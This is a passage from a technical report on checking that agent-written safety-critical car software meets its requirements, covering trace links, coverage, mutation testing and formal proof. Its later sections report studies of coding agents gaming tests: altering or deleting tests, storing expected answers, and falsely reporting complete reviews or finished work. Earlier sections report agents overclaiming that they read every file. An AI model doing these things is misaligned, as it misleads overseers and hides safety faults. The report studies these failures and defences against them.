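| Has the requirement changed since somebody reviewed the code? | Yes, if the link records the version |
| Did the linked tests pass? | Yes, if the agent cannot alter the tests or the results |
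| Does the cited line help to meet the requirement? | No |
| Does the code meet the requirement in every situation? | No, although a failed test can show that it doesn't |
| Is the requirement itself right? | No |

Even the orphan check depends on who can edit the specification, since an agent can add the missing requirement afterwards, as happened with NASA's orphans. In the repositories that Agarwal and colleagues examined, 81.2 per cent of pull requests that changed a specification also changed code. Changing both together is normal when a team adds a feature, but a project that relies on the orphan check should have a person approve each new requirement before the agent can cite it.

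A project can use a second agent to judge the questions that scripts cannot settle. Schlathölter points out that declared links make judging easier, because the judge only has to decide whether one piece of code plausibly implements one requirement, rather than search the whole program. The judge should be given the requirement and the code but not the first agent's explanation, which might bias its verdict. It should preferably be a different model, because Vasileva found that repeated attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same way.

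A judge may also skip links and report that it checked them all. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five reviewing tasks, such as a security audit, in which all the files fitted into the model's context. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4 per cent of those runs, it claimed to have read everything or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, so the rates may be lower on shorter ones. Requiring the agents to divide the work among subagents led to more complete reviews, but the agents were no more honest about the reviews that remained incomplete.

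Smyth and colleagues detected this from the log of each agent's actions, which the agent could not change through its final report. A project can use the same kind of log to accept a verdict on a link only if the judge opened both the requirement and the code, though the verdict may still be wrong.

Prompting the judge for a counterexample is better than prompting it for approval, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the code. For example, if the judge outputs cruise control on, pedal off and brake on as a case that should violate SSR-1.2, a script can run `torque_permitted` with those inputs and get "permitted", which confirms the violation. Finding no counterexample is much weaker evidence, so a person should still read the links for the most serious hazards.

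People also have to read the requirements. If a model writes a requirement with a limit of 250 milliseconds instead of 150, an example from *DO-178C Traceability*, every citation can be true and a judge that compares the code with the requirement will find nothing wrong.

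## Can missing links be recovered from finished code?

A lot of code was written without links to its requirements, or has links that nobody trusts any more. Trace link recovery tries to reconstruct these links with a tool that reads the finished requirements and code and reports which files seem to implement which requirement. Researchers have worked on this since the 1990s, at first by matching words. Language models have improved the results, but the published methods still miss many links or report too many false ones alongside the correct ones.

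### Why the task is hard

*Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on three Java projects whose true links people had already recorded.

| Project | Requirements | Code files | Possible pairs | True links | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTour (tourism) | 58 | 116 | 6,728 | 308 | 4.6% |
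| iTrust (healthcare) | 131 | 226 | 29,606 | 286 | 1.0% |
| Dronology (drones) | 57 | 184 | 10,488 | 393 | 3.7% |

A tool therefore has to pick out a few hundred true links from thousands of pairs, and the wording is often little help. One use case in eTour describes how a tourist leaves feedback about a site, and six files implement it. Some of them use almost the same words as the use case, but `SiteTableModel` never mentions feedback, visits, ratings or comments, and only 30 of the 281 lines in `ControlData` check visits. A tool that evaluates each file separately can easily reject both.

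The wording of requirements also affects how well links can be recovered. *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (Hey and Frattini, 2026) tested five methods on 189 use cases from eTour and iTrust. The methods did worse when several use cases described parts of the same function. They also tended to do worse on sentences with words such as "not" or "never", although that estimate is less certain. This could be a problem for safety work, since most prohibitions contain such a word. Including implementation details seemed to help, possibly because the code uses the same terms, although guidelines advise leaving such details out of requirements.

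Researchers score the methods by precision, the share of reported links that are correct, and recall, the share of correct links that the tool reports. A combined score, F2, gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

If a project has 12 true links and a tool reports 10 links, 6 of them correct, precision is 60 per cent, recall is 50 per cent and F2 is about 52 per cent. F2 gives recall more weight than precision because a reviewer can reject a false link by reading one file, but may have to search the whole program to find a missed one.

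### Retrieval and its ceiling

*LiSSA*, by Fuchß, Hey and colleagues, is widely used as a point of comparison. When they designed it, language models could not process a whole project at once, so LiSSA narrows the search first.

1. An embedding model turns each requirement and each file into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. For each requirement, the program retrieves the 20 files with the most similar lists.
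3. A language model reads the requirement with each of these files in turn and decides whether there is a link.

The language model receives only the files retrieved in the second step, so retrieval sets an upper limit on recall. Banerjee and colleagues measured this limit at 80.5 per cent for eTour, 53.1 per cent for iTrust and 44.8 per cent for Dronology, an average of 59.5 per cent. Dronology's limit is low partly because a requirement can have more true links than the number of files retrieved. One requirement, that every waypoint must have a longitude, latitude and altitude, has 76 true links, so retrieving 20 files will miss at least 56 of them, however good the embedding model is.

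A better language model does not raise this ceiling. When Banerjee and colleagues replaced LiSSA's original model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, average precision rose from 27.8 to 43.6 per cent but recall fell from 51.0 to 42.3 per cent. GPT-5 was more selective and reported fewer links.

### Reading the whole repository

Newer models can read all the code in a small project at once. Banerjee and colleagues used this ability in three methods that each handle one requirement at a time.

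- In whole-repository reading, one agent receives the requirement and every code file, and lists the files that implement it.
- In self-correction, a critic then looks for false links in that list, and another agent revises the list in response.
- In debate, one agent argues for links and another argues against them. Each responds to the other's choices, and a judge decides.

They also compared two prompts. The conservative one asks whether there is a link, and the broad one adds an instruction to prefer false links over missed ones. The table gives GPT-5's averages over the three projects.

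| Method | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (LiSSA) | Conservative | 43.6% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Retrieval (LiSSA) | Broad | 30.2% | 55.1% | 46.6% |
| Whole repository | Conservative | 43.5% | 50.4% | 46.8% |
| Whole repository | Broad | 17.8% | 80.9% | 46.3% |
| Self-correction | Broad | 26.9% | 66.5% | 49.4% |
| Debate | Conservative | 35.8% | 60.2% | 50.8% |
| Debate | Broad | 24.5% | 71.0% | 49.5% |

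When both methods use the broad prompt, whole-repository reading raises recall from retrieval's 55.1 per cent to 80.9 per cent, but the F2 scores are almost equal. Banerjee and colleagues emphasise a larger rise, from 42.3 to 80.9 per cent, which compares retrieval under the conservative prompt with whole-repository reading under the broad one. Whole-repository reading finds links that retrieval cannot reach, but much of that larger rise comes from one sentence added to the prompt.

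Debate found more of the correct files than whole-repository reading did for an iTrust use case in which a health worker can view a laboratory procedure, including the names of the patient and the technician. The procedure's record stores identification numbers instead of names, so other files have to look up the names, and those files' comments never mention laboratories. With the conservative prompt, whole-repository reading found one of the six correct files and debate found three. With the broad prompt, debate found a fourth but also reported 12 wrong files.

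### What can an auditor conclude from a missing link?

Suppose an auditor runs the debate method with the broad prompt on Dronology. The reference links, which a real auditor would not have, show which of the method's answers were correct.

| | True link | No true link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 198 | 554 | 752 |
| Not reported | 195 | 9,541 | 9,736 |
| Total | 393 | 10,095 | 10,488 |

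The auditor receives 752 links, of which 198 (26.3 per cent) are correct. The method found 50.4 per cent of the 393 true links (its recall) and missed the other 195.

If the method reports no link between a requirement and a file, the auditor learns little. Before the run, a randomly chosen pair had a 3.7 per cent chance of being a true link. If the method does not report the pair, the chance is still 2.0 per cent (195/9,736). An auditor usually has a more specific suspicion. Suppose other evidence suggests an even chance that a certain file implements a requirement. The method fails to report 49.6 per cent of true links and 94.5 per cent of pairs with no link, so the chance falls only to

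0.496 / (0.496 + 0.945) ≈ 34 per cent

This assumes that the file is typical of the project. The waypoint requirement, which accounts for 76 of the 393 links, makes the average less reliable. The debate's recall for the other 56 requirements was between 38 and 62 per cent, depending on how many of those 76 links it found.

An auditor can therefore use a missing link to decide where to look, but not as evidence that nobody implemented the requirement. Whole-repository reading with the broad prompt would suit an auditor who worries about omissions. It missed 119 links in Dronology instead of 195, but 1,225 of the 1,499 links it reported were false.

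Like a citation written during coding, a correct link does not show that the code meets the requirement. In the self-correction method, the critic is told to accept a file if it "implements or references" the requirement. By that standard, the faulty version of `torque_permitted` is correctly linked to SSR-1.2, even though it let cruise control drive the car against the brake.

### How well do people vet the candidates?

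Somebody has to check the reported links and reject the false ones. Chitre, Hayes and Dekhtyar (2018), in *Second-Guessing in Tracing Tasks Considered Harmful?*, describe earlier experiments in which analysts corrected lists of varying quality. Analysts tended to improve poor lists a lot but make accurate ones worse, by removing true links and adding false ones. Analysts also tended to be wrong when they took unusually long over a link or reversed an earlier decision, although there were too few cases for statistical significance.

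Chitre and colleagues then tested a tool that warned people when they did either of these things. Of the 14 software engineering students who took part, nine had warnings and five did not. Average recall was 96 per cent with warnings and 77.6 per cent without. Precision was 15.6 per cent with warnings and 8.3 per cent without, so even with warnings, about five in six of the links that people submitted were false. The benefit of the warnings is uncertain because the groups were small and more people without warnings failed to finish.

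People can probably improve a list as poor as the 752 links from Dronology. Rejecting false links will not recover the 195 missing ones, so the reviewer would also have to search the code. If tools become much more accurate, human review may start to remove more true links than false ones. A project team could check for this by mixing in some links already known to be true or false and counting the reviewer's mistakes on them.

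### Old projects and disputed links

All these scores depend on reference links that people made, and researchers have argued about those links for years. *Automating Requirements Traceability* (2018) lists "No one believes our ground truth" among the field's problems. According to *Natural Language Processing for Requirements Traceability* (2024), some studies do not explain how their reference links were made. *Improving the Effectiveness of Traceability Link Recovery using Hierarchical Bayesian Networks* (2020) acknowledges that its reference links may not be perfectly accurate, and defends the common benchmarks partly by noting that earlier studies had accepted them.

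The Dronology reference set may omit some real links and include some false ones, which would distort the figures. *Classifier or Prompt* (2025), a study of links between requirements and legal provisions, found that several links scored as false might be relevant. If the same is true of Dronology, some of the 554 links scored as false are real, and precision is higher than measured. The reference set also links the waypoint requirement to a file called `DummyLockObject`. If links like that one are mistakes, the method missed fewer real links than were counted.

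*TRIAD* (2023) prepared the version of the Dronology benchmark that Banerjee and colleagues used, and kept only code files that already had links. The benchmark therefore also cannot show whether a method that traces backward from code would recognise a file with no reason to exist, such as one containing a function nobody requested.

People wrote these Java projects before coding agents existed, and nobody knows how well the results carry over to code that agents write. Agents might make recovery easier by writing plenty of comments and using consistent names. Whole-repository reading did well on iTrust, where 216 of 226 classes have explanatory comments. But false comments can mislead this method, and eTour has some because a poor translation from Italian changed their meaning. An agent could create the same problem by writing "brake overrides cruise control" above faulty code. The long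 functions that Orlanski and colleagues found in agents' code would also make recovery harder.

The GPT-5 version in these experiments dates from August 2025, so newer models may do considerably better, though there are few results to confirm this. In *R2Code*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used another model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. Their method compares a requirement's purpose, actions, conditions and outputs with those of each piece of code, then checks its own explanation of the link. They report an average F1 score (which weights precision and recall equally) of 73 per cent on five projects, one of them in C#.

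That is far above the other results, but the benchmarks differ. Wang and colleagues' version of iTrust has 1,156 true links instead of 286. An old word-matching method scores an F1 of 59 per cent on it, compared with 22 per cent in Hey and Frattini's tests, so much of the improvement probably comes from the data. The results are also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues report a recall of 70.5 per cent for iTrust, but also count 1,156 correct links, which would be a recall of 100 per cent.

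A project that wants to use a newer model can test it by hiding some links that people have already verified and counting how many it recovers. Unlike a public benchmark score, the result would apply to that project's own language and style.

### Narrower questions in car software

Recovery works better when the requirements follow a pattern and the tool checks for something precise. In *TVR*, Niu, Pan and colleagues (2025) worked with requirements for diagnostic trouble codes, which a car stores for mechanics. Their tool links requirements from customers and other stakeholders to system requirements, not to code. For each pair, it finds similar pairs that engineers have already labelled as valid or invalid and adds them to a language model's prompt as examples. The model then checks whether the system requirement covers the specific message or signal in the stakeholder requirement.

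TVR judged existing links with 98.87 per cent accuracy on 2,132 pairs, and 97.13 per cent on requirements phrased in ways it had not seen. It also identified 502 missing links with 85.5 per cent accuracy. These figures are not comparable with precision and recall on the Java projects, because a tool can be accurate without finding any links. Answering "no link" for every pair in Dronology, for example, would be 96 per cent accurate. Still, the results suggest that a carmaker with consistent requirements and a store of verified links could automate much of the checking between those two levels.

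In *Detecting DTC Requirement-Implementation Inconsistencies Using LLMs*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues checked whether 89 C functions that set or clear fault codes matched their requirements, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know. A language model first rewrote each function as a short structured requirement, with fields such as the condition that enables the check and the actions that follow. It then compared each field with the official requirement and gave a similarity score from 0 to 1. Such a comparison might well expose the faulty `torque_permitted`, because its brake condition differs from the one in SSR-1.2.

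| Average similarity | Functions | Confirmed inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | 31 | 14 |
| Above 0.75 | 55 | 0 |

The study reports 100 per cent precision for severe mismatches, but this is only three out of three. Zhang and colleagues also chose the 0.6 threshold after seeing the experts' verdicts on the same functions. They report precision above 75 per cent for the middle group, although 14 out of 31 is 45 per cent. Finding 17 real inconsistencies in industrial code by checking 34 functions is still a useful result.

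Averaging could hide a serious fault. If four of five fields match perfectly and the enabling condition is completely wrong, the plain average is 0.8, which puts the function in the group that looks safe. For a safety requirement, a low score on any one field should send the function to an engineer.

The tool's first attempt to match code to requirements failed because the two used different terms. The matching worked only after the company supplied its naming convention, under which `Diag_DTC_LostComm_EPS_Test` implements the requirement `LostComm_EPS`. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of company knowledge improved the results far more than switching to a newer model.

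### Reading links from inside the model

A model's internal calculations might show which requirements it used while writing the code. In *Code Gradients*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo tried to find this out using gradients, which measure how much a small change in each word of the prompt would change the model's output. They split each prompt into requirements, combined the gradients for the words in each one, and treated the requirement with the lowest value as the one the model had probably ignored. They then told the model to rewrite its code and pay closer attention to that requirement.

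The experiment used 164 short Python problems and four small models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by 3.1 percentage points at best, and fell in some conditions. Choosing a requirement at random sometimes worked as well as using gradients. When the models rewrote only programs that had failed, random choice beat every gradient method on one of the four models. Some of the improvement therefore came from having a second attempt. The experiment also did not directly test whether the model had neglected the requirement the gradients identified.

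The method also needs access to the model's internals, which customers do not get from companies that offer their models only as an online service. Even with that access, a high gradient would show only that a requirement influenced the code, not that the code meets it.

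## What do coverage checks miss in code written by agents?

Trace links cannot show that code meets its requirements, so projects mostly rely on tests for that and use coverage measures to judge how thorough the tests were. A team that reports "100 per cent coverage" may mean any of three things.

| Measure | What the team counts | What 100 per cent leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Link coverage | Requirements with a link to some code | Whether that code meets the requirement |
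| Requirements coverage | Requirements with at least one test | Whether the tests are thorough, and whether the code also does something nobody asked for |
| Structural coverage | Parts of the code that ran during those tests | Whether the code leaves out something the requirements demand |

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how aviation combines the last two. The team first checks that every requirement has tests, including tests with abnormal inputs, and then measures how much of the code those tests run. Tests written from the code do not count, because they cannot reveal a requirement that nobody implemented.

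### From statements to MC/DC

A decision is an expression that is either true or false, and its conditions are its simplest true-or-false parts. DO-178C uses three measures of structural coverage.

- Statement coverage (Levels A to C) means that every statement ran at least once.
- Decision coverage (Levels A and B) means that every decision came out true at least once and false at least once.
- Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC (Level A), means that the tests also showed each condition changing the outcome of its decision by itself.

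ISO 26262 highly recommends MC/DC for ASIL D, the torque controller's level, and NASA requires it for its own safety-critical software.

The torque decision is "(A or B) and not C", where A is the pedal, B the cruise control and C the brake. It fits on one line, so any single test achieves statement coverage. Decision coverage takes two tests, such as pedal alone and nothing pressed, but code that ignored both the cruise control and the brake would pass them. MC/DC takes four tests, and T-1 to T-4 from the running example happen to achieve it.

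| Test | A (pedal) | B (cruise) | C (brake) | Torque permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-1 | True | False | False | Yes |
| T-2 | False | True | False | Yes |
| T-3 | False | False | False | No |
| T-4 | True | False | True | No |

T-1 and T-3 differ only in the pedal and have different outcomes, so the pedal affects the decision. The same is true of the cruise control in T-2 and T-3, and of the brake in T-1 and T-4.

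A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while testing every combination takes about 69 billion, or almost 22 years at 100 tests per second. Decisions that long are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues describe software from five aircraft units in which 81 per cent of about 20,000 decisions had a single condition, for which decision coverage and MC/DC are the same.

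MC/DC can expose a fault that T-1 to T-4 miss. All four tests pass on the faulty `torque_permitted` shown earlier, which ends in `demand and not (brake and pedal)` and lets cruise control drive the car against the brake. But they don't achieve MC/DC on it, because none of them shows that the `pedal` inside the brackets affects the result. The missing test has the cruise control and brake on and the pedal off. If the tester takes the expected answer, "refused", from SSR-1, the test will fail because the function returns "permitted".

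### Why did this code never run?

According to Hayhurst and colleagues, when no test exercises a piece of code, the tests or the requirements may be incomplete, the code may be dead, or the developers may have deliberately deactivated it in this version of the product.

Suppose an agent adds the creep function, which moves the car forward with both pedals released. T-1 to T-4 call only `torque_permitted`, so the coverage report lists the creep function as never run. If the carmaker wants the function but it has no requirement, the team has to write DR-1 and send it to the safety assessors. If DR-1 already exists, the team has to add a test. If nobody wants the car to creep, the team should delete the function.

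An agent told to raise coverage to 100 per cent can hide this clue, because the quickest way to reach that figure is to write a test that calls the creep function and accepts whatever torque it returns. The report then shows full coverage, and nobody learns that the function has no requirement. It is safer to have the agent list the untested code for a person to review, and to accept a new test only if its expected result comes from a requirement.

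### The missing brake condition

Suppose the agent leaves out the brake condition, so the decision becomes "A or B". T-1, T-2 and T-3 achieve full MC/DC on this shorter decision. Only T-4, which a tester derived from the brake requirement, exposes the omission, because the function permits torque when the pedal and the brake are both pressed. Without T-4, all three structural measures would still be 100 per cent. They are percentages of the code that exists, so leaving out a condition makes full coverage easier to reach.

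Requirements coverage may not help either, because a team could mark SSR-1 as tested after running T-1 alone. If the brake had its own requirement, SSR-1.2, that requirement would show as untested.

Passing existing tests is weak evidence that code meets a new requirement. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) had models reproduce 212 real changes to open-source projects. GPT-4o, now an old model, produced code that passed the project's tests for 124 of them, more than any other model tested. Manual inspection found incorrect code among the passing results, including cases where the model had returned the original code unchanged. Unchanged code can pass if a project's tests check only what the software already did.

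The same gap can remain in carefully developed code. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision, and the compiler passes a standard suite of more than 900 programs. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave it new tests in *SpecBench*. It passed 97.8 per cent of the tests for individual language features but 83.3 per cent of a broader set. Almost all of the difference came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that calls a function with too many arguments. The standard suite checks only that valid programs run correctly, so the requirement to reject invalid ones was untested.

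### Rules that apply to the whole program

Prohibitions are also hard to cover, and some models gradually stop following them in long sessions. If a diagnostics module bypasses `export_data` and opens its own connection, a test of that module can still reach full coverage, because coverage tools record which lines ran, not what they sent. The test environment could monitor all outgoing traffic and fail any test in which location data leaves by another route. That would catch violations only in situations the tests create, whereas a proof can cover every input.

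Security depends largely on what code must not do, and agents' code often works without being secure. Compagna (2026), of Endor Labs, tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 tasks that required fixing real vulnerabilities. The code passed the functional tests in 59.8 per cent of tasks but the security tests in only 19.0 per cent, so in at least 40.8 per cent of tasks it worked but failed the security tests. Endor Labs sells security tools and so has an interest in such results, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

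### Timing and interactions

TSR-1 requires the control unit to cut torque within 50 milliseconds, but tests can reach full coverage even if the cut takes 500 milliseconds. Measuring coverage can also change the timing, because many tools insert extra instructions into the program to record what runs. A team therefore has to run the timing tests on the program without those instructions as well.

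Coverage checks can also miss faults that depend on the order of events. On Mars Polar Lander, the software stored the fatal value when the legs unfolded and used it only much later. Tests could run every line of the touchdown code without running it in that order. At Levels A to C, DO-178C has a separate objective for how components exchange data and control each other.

Zhao and colleagues measured how often agents' programs fail when features interact. They set agents 30 tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the hidden tests, which combined features that the specification required to work together. Nearly all the agents' programs did well on the visible tests. One database program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Its code for joining tables and its code for grouping rows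 did not share information, so queries that needed both failed.

Larger programs had worse failures. For tasks with a reference solution under 10,000 lines, the largest gap between visible and hidden scores was 21 percentage points, and for those above 25,000 lines it reached 100. Size only roughly predicts these failures, since some small tasks also involved difficult interactions. The creep function would cause an interaction failure in the torque controller if it added torque that `torque_permitted` had disallowed.

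### Libraries, settings and prompts

Teams usually measure coverage only on the source files they wrote. If an agent adds a third-party library to compress crash reports, thousands of lines may enter the product without a corresponding requirement and not appear in the coverage report. The compiler also changes the team's own code, so tests that cover every source statement can miss compiled ones. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that such tests may cover 75 per cent or less of the compiled statements.

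Changing a setting can change a program's behaviour without changing any code. If the limit on creep torque is in a configuration file, an agent can double it and the coverage figures will stay the same. DO-178C requires developers to verify such data along with the program. Prompts raise the same problem in products that contain a language model. If the car has a voice assistant, one test covers the line that sends the assistant its instructions, whether or not those instructions allow it to share the driver's location. Libraries, configuration files and prompts all need their own requirements, recorded versions and tests.

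### Design choices that nobody recorded

An agent might write the torque function like this:

```python
def torque_permitted(pedal, cruise, brake=False):
    return (pedal or cruise) and not brake
```

The logic is correct, and T-1 to T-4 achieve full MC/DC if each test supplies all three values. But the agent's code also assumes the brake is off when a caller omits its value. If another module calls the function with only the pedal and cruise values, the motor may keep pulling while the driver brakes.

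That default is a derived requirement, so it should have gone back to the safety assessment. The assessors would probably have rejected it and made the brake value compulsory. Hayhurst and colleagues warn that if developers do not document a derived requirement, it will probably have no tests, and requirements coverage analysis will have no basis for reporting that they are missing. Structural coverage also misses the default, because every test runs the line that contains it.

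Agents routinely make choices that the requirements did not settle, such as how often to retry a failed connection or how long to trust an old sensor reading. Nobody seems to have measured how many of these choices go unrecorded. A project can require the agent to list them all. This takes little effort and gives the safety assessors something to review, but it does not show that the list is complete.

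### One misreading in both the code and the tests

Suppose an agent takes "the brake overrides the accelerator" to apply only to the pedal and writes the faulty condition `demand and not (brake and pedal)`. The coverage tool reports that MC/DC needs one more test, with the cruise control and brake on. The agent adds the test with "permitted" as the expected answer, based on the same misreading. Every test now passes with full MC/DC, but the cruise control can still drive the car while the brake is on.

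Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how well tests written by models detect faults in model-written code. Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote solutions to short Python problems. The researchers kept one faulty solution per problem, preferring faults that were hard to find and discarding any solution that failed more than half of the reference tests. The models then wrote tests under different conditions. A test counted as detecting the fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

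Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code, in the same session, detected about 14 per cent of the faults, compared with 25 per cent for tests it wrote in a new session from the task description alone. All five models detected more faults without the code. Showing a model both the description and the code was almost as bad as showing it only the code, which suggests that the models then relied mainly on the code. Prompting them to reason step by step or check their own tests did not remove the disadvantage.

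Coverage did not reveal this. Tests from the description and tests from the same session both covered between 95 and 99 per cent of lines on average. Tests written after the code also often ran the faulty behaviour without detecting it, so wrong expected answers probably explain part of the difference. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) similarly found that coverage was a moderate or even strong guide to how many bugs model-written tests would find if the model had seen correct code, but not if it had seen buggy code. An auditor cannot know in advance whether the code the model saw was correct.

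The detection rates were low partly because the chosen faults were difficult, and the problems were much smaller than a car's software. The comparison between the conditions is more informative than the rates.

### Agents that game the tests

Agents can also make tests pass without meeting the requirement, by changing the tests or writing code that works only for the tested cases. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is supposed to measure.

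*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made agents' gaming of tests easy to detect. The researchers altered the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification, then told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone and report any conflict. An agent could pass only by breaking these instructions. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent when one expected value was wrong and 54 per cent when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed 2.9 per cent.

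Later models have improved, though the tests differ too much to give a single trend. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations, gives Claude Mythos Preview a reward-hacking rate of 37.5 per cent on impossible coding problems, or 20.0 per cent when the prompt discouraged hacking. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0 and 37.5 per cent, respectively. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

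Gaming is rarer in ordinary work than on impossible tasks, which are meant to provoke it. Zhao and colleagues call every gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking, but their inspection found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most failures came from features that did not work together or from neglected edge cases. In one of the exploits, an agent first wrote a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It later produced a fake that stored the answers to the visible tests, passing 97 per cent of them and none of the hidden ones. The program managing the run kept the fake because it had the higher visible score. A team that automatically keeps whichever version passes the most tests can make the same mistake.

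Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2 per cent. In one session, an agent deleted a failing test it was supposed to convert, then reported the conversion complete. A script can catch this by comparing the list of tests before and after each change, provided a person must approve every deletion.

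### Hidden tests and independent authors

The most direct defence against gaming is to hide the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid them, the pass rate on impossible tasks fell to nearly zero, but the agents also did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance on ordinary tasks and prevented some of the gaming. It did not prevent agents from writing code that works only for the tested cases.

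*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) suggests how much hiding tests can lower agents' performance. GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher when they could see the tests for earlier requests. The agents could use the tests to detect when they had broken old features, and to learn names and conventions that later requests relied on. A project could put those names in the specification and keep the tests hidden.

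Letting agents stop and flag a task for a person also helped. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, this cut GPT-5's rate on the contradictory tests from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, but had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92 to 1 per cent on short problems, but only from 66 to 54 per cent on real projects.

Showing the agent more tests is less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap for one database task shrank from 35 to 9 points, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a language model judge was highly effective at detecting gaming in clear cases, and that hidden tests added little. Hidden tests are still useful because they also find honest mistakes.

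Who writes a test matters as much as who can see it. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, moving test writing to a new session, without the code, recovered about 11 percentage points of fault detection. This advantage persisted when the task description was deliberately vague. The tests still missed three in four of the selected faults, possibly in part because the same model tends to misread a task the same way twice. A different model or a human tester might do better, but the experiment included neither.

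### Mutation testing

Mutation testing checks the tests by planting faults in the code. As *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) explains, a tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with a small change. The tests kill a mutant if they give a different result on it than on the original program. Otherwise, it survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Here are three mutants of the correct torque decision.

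| Mutant | Result with T-1 to T-4 |
|---|---|
| (A and B) and not C | Killed: T-1 and T-2 fail |
| A or B | Killed: T-4 fails |
| (A or B) and not (A and C) | Survives: all four pass |

The surviving mutant is the same faulty function as before, so the team needs a fifth test, with both the cruise control and the brake on, even though T-1 to T-4 give full MC/DC on the correct code. Mutation testing can also reveal a choice that nobody recorded. If a tool changes `brake=False` to `brake=True` in the earlier example, every test still passes because none relies on the default. Somebody then has to decide what the default should be.

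Simple mutation tools mostly swap one operator for another and might never produce that surviving mutant. Language models can generate more realistic faults. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes a system at Meta that creates mutants for particular kinds of fault and then writes tests to kill them. It also reviews earlier research that found coverage is not strongly correlated with a test suite's effectiveness after controlling for the number of tests, whereas killing mutants does correlate with finding real faults. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a method that feeds mutation testing results back to the model so it can improve its tests. The correlation does not show how many more faults a team would find in an agent's code, so the benefit of mutation testing is harder to quantify than that of writing tests in a new session.

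Mutation testing also starts from existing code. If the agent left out the brake, the tool will mutate "A or B", and T-1 to T-3 will kill mutants such as "A and B" even though the brake is missing. Tests with wrong expected answers can also kill mutants, because they fail whenever the faulty behaviour changes. Somebody who has read the brake requirement correctly still has to write the brake test.

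## Can formal proof replace the link between requirement and code?

A test checks the code on one set of inputs, whereas a formal proof covers every input. If an engineer writes SSR-1 as a mathematical statement about `torque_permitted`, a program called a prover can check whether the code satisfies it. Nobody has to trust a comment or a matrix entry that links the requirement to the code. But the proof is only about the formal statement, so somebody still has to check that the statement means the same thing as the requirement.

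### A contract for the torque function

The formal statement usually takes the form of a contract. Its precondition is what must be true when another part of the program calls the function, and its postcondition is what the function guarantees when it returns. Logicians write

{P} C {Q}

which means that if the precondition P holds and the code C finishes, the postcondition Q holds afterwards. Here is a contract for the torque function in Verus, a prover for the programming language Rust. The code below it is the version that leaves out the brake.

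```rust
fn torque_permitted(pedal: bool, cruise: bool, brake: bool) -> (permitted: bool)
    ensures permitted == ((pedal || cruise) && !brake)
{
    pedal || cruise
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition, in which `||` means "or", `&&` means "and" and `!` means "not". There is no precondition, so the function has to give the right answer for any inputs. Verus combines the code with the postcondition and gets a claim that must hold for all values:

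(pedal or cruise) = ((pedal or cruise) and not brake)

A solver then searches for inputs that make the claim false. With the pedal and brake on and the cruise control off, the left side is true and the right side is false, so Verus rejects the function. It would also reject the version that lets cruise control drive the car against the brake, even though that version passed T-1 to T-4. Once the agent adds the missing condition to the code, the two sides are identical and the function passes.

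A tester could run all eight combinations of these three inputs. Proof is more useful when the inputs are numbers. Two 16-bit sensor readings, for example, have about 4.3 billion combinations.

The contract covers only this function. Other code, such as the creep function, could still add torque. To rule that out, the team needs another contract on the last function before the motor, requiring that it never command drive torque that `torque_permitted` has rejected.

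### How FORGE gets from a requirement to a proof

Few programmers know how to write formal specifications. FORGE, a system by Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), lets them work in ordinary Java and generates the formal part from their code.

1. An engineer writes numbered requirements and a description of the system in plain language.
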